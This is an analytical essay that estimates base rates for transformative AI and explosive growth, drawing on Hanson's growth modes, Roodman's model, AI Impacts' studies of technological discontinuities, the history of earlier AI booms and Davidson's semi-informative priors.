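Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, studied how growth changed in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that time these are really estimates of population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He fitted them with a sequence of growth modes, long eras in which output doubles at a roughly steady pace. In 2008 he summarised the result in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

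| Growth mode | Doubling time | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 so far |

Each change made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast, and took less time than the old economy needed to double once.

In the model, a new mode begins as a small sector inside the old economy and speeds up total growth only once it has become a large part of the whole. Suppose a sector makes up a thousandth of an economy that otherwise barely grows, and doubles every 15 years. It needs ten doublings, or 150 years, to match the rest, and for most of that time it hardly affects total output. The change is sharper if the new sector competes with the old one. Farming competed with foraging for land and labour, so it took over abruptly. Industry and farming improved each other's methods, and the industrial revolution was much more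 gradual.

Another change of the same size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson gives a range of a week to a month, which fits better with his preferred version of the model, where industry has an underlying doubling time of about six years. He doubts that improving any single industry could have this effect, because each is a small part of the economy. But wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so he expects the cause to be machines that can replace human labour.

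Hanson's dates for the next change are much less precise than his growth rates. If each era lasts about as many doublings as the last two, the industrial era should already have ended. If it lasts 16 doublings, as many as animal brains went through before humans appeared, the change comes by about 2075. Across several versions of the estimate, the dates range from 1963 to 2162. He also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. A simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it placed the shift to industry 40 years too late. He concluded that the method is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. A later version of the paper, Hanson (2000), says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

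We can also use his counts to calculate a base rate, without assuming that eras have a typical length. There have been two changes in about two million years, or one in a million per year. There have also been two changes in 26 doublings, or one in 13 per doubling. With a doubling time of 15 years, a 1-in-13 chance per doubling is a yearly hazard of

1 − (12/13)^(1/15) ≈ 0.53%.

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 5,000, though both come from the same history. In the next table, we start counting at the beginning of farming, which leaves only one change, the industrial revolution.

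| Start of the count | Changes | Chance per year, counting years | Chance per year, counting doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two million years ago | 2 in 26 doublings | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 190 |
| 10,000 years ago | 1 in 17 doublings | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 250 |

The later start raises the estimate from the calendar count a hundredfold but changes the estimate from counting doublings by only a quarter, which is one reason to prefer doublings. Another is that a calendar count gives a year in which a few million foragers might have made a discovery the same weight as a year with billions of people and modern laboratories. Ord counted lives instead of centuries for much the same reason.

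The figure of 0.53% is rough. With only two events, the conventional 95% confidence interval for the chance per doubling runs from about 1% to 25%. The figure also assumes that this chance is constant, but Hanson suggests that opportunities to discover a new mode might be proportional to the size of the economy, which would make each doubling within an era more likely to bring a change than the one before. Calling the present era "overdue" for a change is too strong, because at 1 in 13 per doubling, an era has a 45% chance of lasting through ten doublings without one.

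### One accelerating curve

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to describe the whole history with a single curve. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out random shocks, the rule he fitted is

*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is output, *g* is its growth rate and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's estimate of *B* is about 0.55, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the previous one. If one doubling took 20 years, the next would take 13.7 and the one after that 9.3. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 63 years.

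An economy can't become infinite, so the model must fail before then. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign of instability, and perhaps of growth that continues until it meets some limit the model leaves out. Earlier attempts show why such dates shouldn't be taken literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. A curve of this type that Hanson fitted to world output became infinite in 2004.

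Roodman added random shocks to his model to test whether the explosion was avoidable. He simulated 10,000 histories starting from 2019, and output eventually exploded in practically all of them. The median explosion year was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years on either side. His colleague Tom Davidson asked the more useful question of when world output would first grow by more than 30% in a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he reports a median of 2043 from Roodman's model, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

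If that range leaves out 10% at each end, the average yearly hazard is about 0.7% from 2019 to 2034 and about 6% from 2034 to 2043. So even a model in which explosive growth is nearly inevitable gives only a small chance for 2026. The chances are much higher in the 2030s and 2040s.

Roodman also checked how well the model predicts each part of history from what came before. If the model were good, actual output would fall at percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 of the simulated paths. When the model is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those predictions included the fast growth of the preceding decades. All four data points since 1990 were at low percentiles. Growth was too fast for Roodman's curve during industrialisation, and recent growth has been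 too slow and steady.

### How much the ancient figures can bear

Hanson and Roodman both depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined where those estimates come from. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that until recently growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel also found very little support in archaeological data for steady acceleration. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a long-running trend does.

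Small errors in old population figures can create or hide an acceleration. If the estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the average growth rate over the next 1,500 years is off by 0.027 percentage points a year. That is more than a third of the growth rate of a population that doubles every 1,000 years, which is about 0.07% a year.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted this criticism in his reply to Garfinkel, but argued that discarding bad data removes evidence on both sides and returns us to our priors. He thought a single process of noisy acceleration was simpler than three eras with their own growth rates, and that it fitted the better data since 1500 much more closely. However, Davidson notes that one slow transition would also produce rising growth from 1500 to 1900.

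In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that it mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer had claimed. Any value above zero, including his own estimate of 0.55, leads to an explosion if the trend continues. He also conceded that growth may speed up in separate episodes, and that all of them may be in the past. Episodic growth doesn't imply a calm future, though, since Hanson's model has episodes and predicts a more abrupt change than Roodman's.

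The best evidence for acceleration that doesn't rely on the population totals comes from regions that were cut off from each other. Davidson reports that Kremer ranked five such regions by population in 10,000 BC and by technology in 1500, and the two rankings matched exactly. A perfect match had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck. But the larger regions may have had other advantages, such as more plants and animals suitable for farming. The result supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, but we can't use it to predict when growth will next speed up.

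### A century of steady growth

For near-term forecasts, the last hundred years matter more than ancient population figures. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up and perhaps some slowing. Davidson thinks growth stopped accelerating because a feedback loop ended when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. In his account, until about 1880 new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. After that, higher output made people richer and better educated rather than more numerous.

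If that is right, Roodman's curve describes conditions that no longer hold, and its dates shouldn't be trusted as they stand. But AI that could do nearly all human work would restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers. So Davidson uses the curve to estimate what would happen after such AI arrives, not when it will arrive. He gives more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century, and more than a one-third chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Together these give a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. A chance of exactly 10% between 2021 and 2100 would mean an average hazard of 0.13% a year, about a quarter of the figure from counting doublings.

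Each side argues that the other's models rely on a coincidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the explosive models depend on a "knife edge". If AI replaces all labour, output depends only on inputs that the economy can accumulate. Growth then explodes if doubling those inputs yields slightly more than double the output, but eventually settles down if it yields slightly less. Davidson makes a similar complaint about models of steady growth, most of which need some quantity to have exactly the right value. He infers that the past century of steady growth may be temporary. A future slowdown is then as plausible as an explosion, and he expects a slowdown if AI doesn't automate most work.

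Davidson cites a survey of economists in which every expert was 90% sure that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. The survey included figures for the twentieth century but nothing about the longer history and no questions about AI, so the answers are weak evidence about what AI would do.

### What output in 2025 and 2026 can tell us

World output grew by far less than 30% a year in 2025 and 2026. This is very weak evidence against Roodman's model, which gave growth above 30% only about a 10% chance of appearing by 2034. The model therefore implied at least a 90% chance of no such growth in 2025 and 2026, so those two years favor a theory that rules out explosive growth by a Bayes factor of at most 1.1.

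Smaller movements are even harder to interpret. Hanson worked out how a change of growth mode might begin, using 2041 as an example. In the first noticeable year, the growth rate rises by 6%, for example from 3% to 3.18%. The effect a year earlier is less than a fifteenth as large. Yet within six years of the first noticeable effect, the economy grows by a larger factor than in all of history before then. World growth normally varies between slightly below zero and about 7% a year, so nobody could detect the start of such a change from annual output.

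Productivity figures have the same weakness. Davidson counts even a rise to 4% growth in the leading economies as compatible with the ordinary forecast, so one or two strong years for productivity wouldn't show that a new era had begun. But he thought the lack of any sign in economic data was a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040. That reasoning is weaker if the change is abrupt, because the warning might last only a few years, as in Hanson's example.

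### Why history may only seem to speed up

Besides economic output, we can measure the pace of history by the gaps between major events. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, by the German AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, does this for computing. It starts with the first mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working machines came about a century after that, and the World Wide Web followed half a century later, in 1990. If each gap is half as long as the one before, the next great change was due in 2015 and the one after that in 2027 or 2028. The gaps after 1990 add up to 50 years, so the series ends in 2040. Schmidhuber gave a range of 2030 to 2040.

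He then asked whether the pattern, which he also saw in 40,000 years of human history, might come from the way people remember. Suppose one important event happens every year. A historian who lists ten events from the last 10 years, ten from the 20 years before those and ten from the 40 years before those will list events one, two and four years apart. History will seem to speed up towards the historian's own time, whether the historian is writing in 1800 or 2200.

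The choice of events adds to the problem, because nearly any year in a busy field offers a candidate. Someone who believes in the series can name deep learning or the transformer as the great change due in 2015. In another paper, Schmidhuber (2006) makes the related point that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-run importance.

This weakens one part of Karnofsky's case. He notes that Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery starts four million years ago but spends 553 of its 654 pages on the period after 1500. Karnofsky admits that such books may favour the recent past, but thinks the overall impression is right. Even Garfinkel accepts that output has risen over the last three centuries, and the evidence for that rise doesn't depend on which inventions people remember. The bias is more serious for claims about the present decade, because people remember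 last year's breakthroughs in detail and have forgotten most of the ones that seemed just as important in 1985.

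## How often have technologies jumped ahead, and how did earlier AI booms end?

People's memories exaggerate how special their own time is, but we have measurements for many technologies, such as record speeds, heights and prices. We can use these to check how often progress has jumped ahead of its trend, and therefore how surprising such a jump would be in AI. AI's history also provides a base rate, because leading researchers have wrongly expected human-level machines to arrive soon in the past.

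### Measuring a jump in years

Katja Grace and her colleagues looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). They started with inventions they suspected of causing a jump, offered a bounty for more suggestions, and searched for historical data on each. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

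They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress but took only five, so the machine is 95 years early. Korzekwa's *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020) uses the George Washington Bridge in New York as a real example. The record span of a suspension bridge rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over a century at the old pace.

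The team ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out. It found 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 14 were both large and robust.

Ten events caused those 14 jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials. The nuclear jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from half as powerful as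 TNT to twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. The average trend had one such jump per thousand years.

### Where jumps happen

Jumps were most common in features that weren't the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind had an average of 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 had 0.7. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. AI Impacts found no jump from some inventions that mattered far more. It found none in the reduction of American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known contest in 2012 and helped to start the present boom.

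Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but until 1919 none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic nonstop. The first one that did was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace suggests that someone who followed both rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted the intercontinental missile's jump in 1957. AI could produce a similar surprise if its reliability improved gradually until companies could trust it with a whole job.

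The size of a jump also depends on which growth curve one extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships were growing at a steady or exponential rate. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along an accelerating curve, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

Jumps measured in years are harder to achieve in a fast-moving field. If the computing power available to AI triples every year, as 80,000 Hours estimates, a ten-year jump would require a sudden 59,000-fold increase. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimated that even a secret trillion-dollar American project, at a time when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million, would have put AI slightly less than four years ahead of its trend. The lack of jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence that its progress has been ordinary.

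For the speed claim, a lasting change of pace matters more than a single jump. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 ceramic, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. After the printing press, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. If this pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming, but Grace warns that someone should check the pattern before relying on it.

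### How famous technologies distort the base rate

The AI Impacts team treats its 32% as a loose upper limit because it chose trends that it suspected of jumping. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

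Sempere then assumed that a closer study would find a third of the big jumps to be large and robust. That left 4 technologies in 50, which he rounded up to 10%. Excluding printing, the技术 technologies that jumped did so an average of 88 years after they began, counting from 1750 for older ones. From this he estimated a yearly chance of about 1% for a technology that will jump at some point, and so 0.1% for one picked at random. For AI he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which gives 0.6% a year, but he admitted that he had no principled way of making these adjustments.

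The 0.1% matches the AI Impacts figure, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Sempere's "one third" seems to come from the AI Impacts study and both lists favour famous technologies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 technologies made a big jump. An encyclopedia lists half of those 20, because the jumps made them famous, and 4% of the other 980. About a fifth of the 49 technologies it lists made a big jump, compared with 2% of all technologies. For AI, we want to know how often technologies jump after becoming famous for other reasons, and neither study provides that.

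The AI Impacts count may also be too low, because the team studied some trends only for short periods and could have missed jumps outside them. Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. A commenter from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three.

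AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps of more than ten years as rare. In 2020 Grace wrote that they were still not very common, but more common than she had thought, partly because her team kept finding them where it wasn't looking. Neither study gives the chance of transformative AI. A jump in AI need not transform anything, and AI can reach a milestone without a jump, as it did in chess.

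### The boom of 1956 to 1973

Earlier AI booms are a closer comparison for the arrival claim because some participants expected human-level machines. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of the field and traced many of its famous predictions to their original sources. He places the peak of excitement between 1956, the year of a founding conference at Dartmouth College, and 1973.

Early predictions about AI were ambitious. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the most difficult problems in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation.

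Researchers built programs that played games, proved theorems and learned from experience, but their methods worked only on carefully simplified problems. Shakey, a celebrated robot at Stanford, could barely get down a straight corridor. Funding then fell in one area after another. In 1966 an American committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Funding for neural networks nearly disappeared after a 1969 book co-written by Minsky proved that simple networks had severe limits. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding for AI fell at about the same time.

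### How widespread was the optimism?

The best-known predictions make the field seem more optimistic than it was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser doubts the article's accuracy because it contains many obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including some manual work and face-to-face services.

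A survey from 1972 is better evidence. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. So even near the end of the boom, only about a quarter expected such machines by 1992. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new kind of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single one had a simple job. Two years later he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from imitating the brain's nerve cells for another decade or two.

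### The boom of the early 1980s

In the next boom, companies promised less and built expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. One configured customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated 40 million dollars a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes.

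Muehlhauser found little sign that people expected human-level machines from this boom. In a collection of published forecasts, he counted only three individual predictions of such machines between 1971 and 1992, all based on the growth of computing power. Researchers who remembered the earlier disappointment warned against overselling, and some coined the term "AI winter" at a meeting in 1984. The boom ended in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and companies found expert systems expensive to maintain and unreliable outside their narrow areas.

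The first boom failed to produce the general intelligence its leaders had expected. The second produced useful products, but they earned less than investors had hoped. So only the first is a clear case of people expecting transformative AI and not getting it.

### Has AI always been twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the common joke that AI is always twenty years away against 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. They concluded that experts did no better than amateurs. They also found little support for the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

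The comparison with amateurs rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Armstrong's recalculation, reported in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, shows that the groups do differ. Among researchers working on general intelligence, 54% had named a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The people who had chosen to work on general intelligence were among the most optimistic.

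Forecasters can keep pushing back a date and still be reasoning well. If human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it arrives within the next 20 years stays at 50% for as long as it hasn't arrived. Someone could therefore have said "twenty years" in 1956 and again in 2012 without contradiction. But at that rate, there was only a 1 in 7 chance that human-level AI wouldn't arrive in those 56 years, so the wait counts against such forecasts.

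Armstrong and Sotala also found it worrying that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. Some of the resemblance is unavoidable, because a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 22 years ahead. They gave better general reasons for distrusting such forecasts. Experts do well when they get quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received any. People can also estimate how long a large amount of routine work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea, such as how to prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

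Forecasts about other subjects are little help in judging these. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to score.

### Two booms are too few

If we count two earlier booms and no transformation, Laplace's rule gives the third boom a chance of transformation of (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 1 in 4. The Jeffreys prior, which adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, gives 0.5/3, or 1 in 6. If the present boom began in 2012 and lasts 20 years (an invented length), these chances work out to 1.4% and 0.9% a year.

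Nearly all of this comes from the rules rather than from history. Before any booms, both rules would have given a chance of 1 in 2. Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and after two failures its 95% range still runs from under 1% to 71%. The failures also do little to settle a disagreement about the success rate. Someone who gives each boom a 10% chance of success should expect two failures 81% of the time, and someone who gives each a 1% chance should expect them 98% of the time. The Bayes factor in favour of the 1% estimate is only 1.2.

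Even the count of two failed booms is open to dispute. The historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years, which leaves hardly any winter after 1973, so we could count a single long boom. If we leave out expert systems because few people expected them to lead to general intelligence, one failure remains, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 3. If we count machine translation and early neural networks as separate booms, there are four failures and the chance is 1 in 6.

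### Steam engines and breakthroughs

We could instead compare AI with general-purpose technologies, which spread through nearly the whole economy. Steam and electricity are the usual examples. Whether they count as successes depends on how much change we require. Both permanently changed most of life, so at the middle level they are two successes out of two. At the top level, one might count only steam, for the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would count neither on its own.

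A longer list has the same problem. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, describe 13 turning points, from the control of fire to space exploration. Two of them, the domestication of plants and animals and the steam engine, belong to the revolutions that define the top level. But they chose these 13 for having changed the world, and they note that other promising technologies came to little.

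The last row of the table uses breakthroughs within AI as its reference class. It counts AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and the step-by-step reasoning models of 2024, though there is no agreed list of breakthroughs.

| Reference class | What counts as success | Successes | Chance for the next case, by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI booms | Transformative AI | 0 of 2 | 1 in 4 |
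| Steam and electricity | Top-level change from one technology alone | 0 of 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Steam and electricity | Top-level change, crediting steam | 1 of 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Steam and electricity | Lasting change to most of life | 2 of 2 | 3 in 4 |
| 13 turning points in history | Top-level change | 2 of 13 | 1 in 5 |
| AI breakthroughs since 2012 | Transformative AI | 0 of 3 | 1 in 5 |

None of these figures is a chance per year. The figure for steam and electricity is the chance that AI ever has such an effect, which could take a century. To get a yearly chance for breakthroughs, we also need to know how often they happen. There were three in the 14 years from 2012 to 2025, so the chance of another in the next year is (3 + 1)/(14 + 2), or 1 in 4. Multiplying this by the 1 in 5 chance that a breakthrough is the decisive one gives 5% a year.

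This figure hardly depends on what we call a breakthrough. If a looser definition gives ten breakthroughs in the same 14 years, the chance of another next year rises to 11 in 16, but the chance that it is decisive falls to 1 in 12, and multiplying the two gives 5.7%. The starting date matters much more. If we count from 1956 instead of 2012, either number of breakthroughs gives little more than 1% a year.

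### When should a base rate overrule an argument?

Forecasters take the outside view when they reason from a reference class of similar cases, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case itself. The outside view can support optimists as well as sceptics, depending on the reference class. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of Kurzweil, who grouped AI with computer chips, hard drives and networks, all of which had improved exponentially, and concluded that AI would do the same. Someone who grouped AI with earlier hype would conclude the opposite.

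The base rate should outweigh a startup founder's arguments that their company will be the next Google. People can roughly agree on what would count as the next Google, and most founders who failed also had detailed arguments for why they would succeed. An argument that is as common among failures as among successes has a Bayes factor of 1, however persuasive it sounds.

For AI, it matters whether the optimists of the 1960s made the same arguments as today's. Some of them wrongly thought that a machine that played great chess would have captured the essence of intelligence. Today's forecasts often extend measured trends, but so did some predictions in the old collections. Karnofsky concludes that expectations were probably too high before 1973, but that the history gives little reason to demand extraordinary evidence from careful forecasts today. He relies on Muehlhauser's review, which his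 own organisation commissioned, though the 1972 survey supports his conclusion.

In the 1960s, the details of AI methods were a better guide than a base rate, because there had been no earlier AI booms to calculate one from. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised those methods in a 1965 report that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with sceptics such as Shannon after more than 40. He has the benefit of hindsight, which makes it easier to pick the right side.

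Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing an outside view by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. The count of AI booms does badly on this test. If the 1969 book on neural networks had been less discouraging, or Lighthill had written a kinder report, the first boom might have continued into the second, changing the count without making human-level AI any easier to build. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does better, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe.

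Comparing AI with a class of past technologies decides the answer in advance if the class is defined by how those technologies turned out. People call steam a general-purpose technology because it spread everywhere, so anyone who puts AI in the same class has already assumed much of what they want to show. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* raises a similar objection to people who choose the time window and the metric to fit their story.

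It is also easy to count the same fact twice. Someone may point out that far more money goes into AI now than in 1970 or 1985. She can reject the class of earlier booms for this reason, or she can keep the class and use the money as evidence for raising its 1 in 4. If she moves AI to a more promising class because of the money and then raises the estimate again for the same reason, she is counting the money twice, like a family that starts from the failure rate for old boilers and then raises it because its boiler is old.

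## How can years of effort without success be turned into a yearly chance?

Two earlier booms are too few cases to tell us much. But researchers have been trying to build general intelligence since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and we could treat each of those 70 or so years as a separate case. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives a method for turning such a record into a forecast. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned each year only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. He asks what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036, counting a system as AGI only if it matches humans and costs no more than they do.

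### Real and imaginary trials

The method treats each unit of effort as a trial, like a draw in a lottery, with a chance of success that stays the same but that nobody knows. Four inputs then fix the estimate:

- the first-trial probability *f*, which is the chance you would have given to success on the very first trial;
- the number of virtual successes *v*, which sets how firmly you hold that opinion;
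- the start date, before which failures don't count;
- the definition of a trial, such as a year of research.

You begin as though you had already seen *v* successes in *v*/*f* trials. Each real failure adds one to the trials and nothing to the successes, so after *n* failures the chance of success on the next trial is

*v* / (*v*/*f* + *n*).

Laplace's rule is the special case where *v* is 1 and *f* is 1/2. After 70 failed years, it gives the next year a chance of 1 in 72, or 1.4%. If *f* is 1/300 instead, the chance is 1 in 370, or 0.27%.

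Suppose that *f* is 1/100 and that 50 years of effort have failed. If *v* is 10, the estimate barely falls, to 1/105. If *v* is 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which seems too much, since 50 failures are not very surprising when the chance is 1 in 100 a year. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, which gives an estimate of 1/150. With that value, an *f* of 1/300 means that in 1956 you would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

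The start date matters less than one might expect. If *f* is 1/300, counting from 1956 gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, gives 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, lowers the chance to 0.22%, but only if every year counts equally. When Davidson weights each year by how much technology advanced in it, using French output per person as a rough measure, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 trials and the chance is 3.1%. Ord similarly counted lives instead of centuries.

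### The trouble with starting at one half

Davidson rejects Laplace's rule because it implies that in 1956 the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on how long a trial is, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. This dependence disappears if you choose *f* to match a chance over a fixed period, such as 10% in the first 20 years, because shorter trials then get a smaller *f*.

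The early optimism of Laplace's rule also raises its later forecasts. Counting from 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, nearly five times the figure for an *f* of 1/300. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, Davidson compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month.

Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the discussion under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He calculated that if we rule out AGI before 2028, the rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, whether we count in years or days. That estimate doesn't look absurd. Davidson replied that his own method gives about 4% on the same assumption.

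Sempere also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. Perhaps we call AGI "highly ambitious", and so choose a low *f*, only because 65 years of work have failed to produce it. If so, we shouldn't lower the estimate again for those years. Davidson answered that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour, but he conceded that hindsight might have made his range for *f* too low.

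His best argument against Laplace's rule is that it does badly when weighed against another hypothesis. Suppose that in 1956 you gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise trusted Laplace. The rule makes 64 years of failure very unlikely, so by 2020 you should be more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible, and your chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%. If you had started with a less optimistic *f* of 1/100, you would be only 29% sure that AGI is impossible, and your chance of AGI by 2036 would be higher, at 6.3%.

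Under the formula, seventy failures cut an *f* of 1/2 to 1/72, but an *f* of 1/1000 only to 1/1070. The long record of failure is therefore a good reason not to be very confident that AGI is about to arrive, but a poor reason to think the chance is tiny. A sceptic who thinks it is tiny must have believed from the start that AGI would take many centuries, or must be relying on other evidence.

### Where one in 300 comes from

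Davidson chose *f* by comparing AGI with four groups of cases. He considers all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Reasoning | Value of *f* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures | 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been two, and more are likely when technology advances quickly | Below 1/130 | Some |
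| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | There were about ten, and a higher *f* would predict too many successes per decade | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a year | 1/170 | Least |

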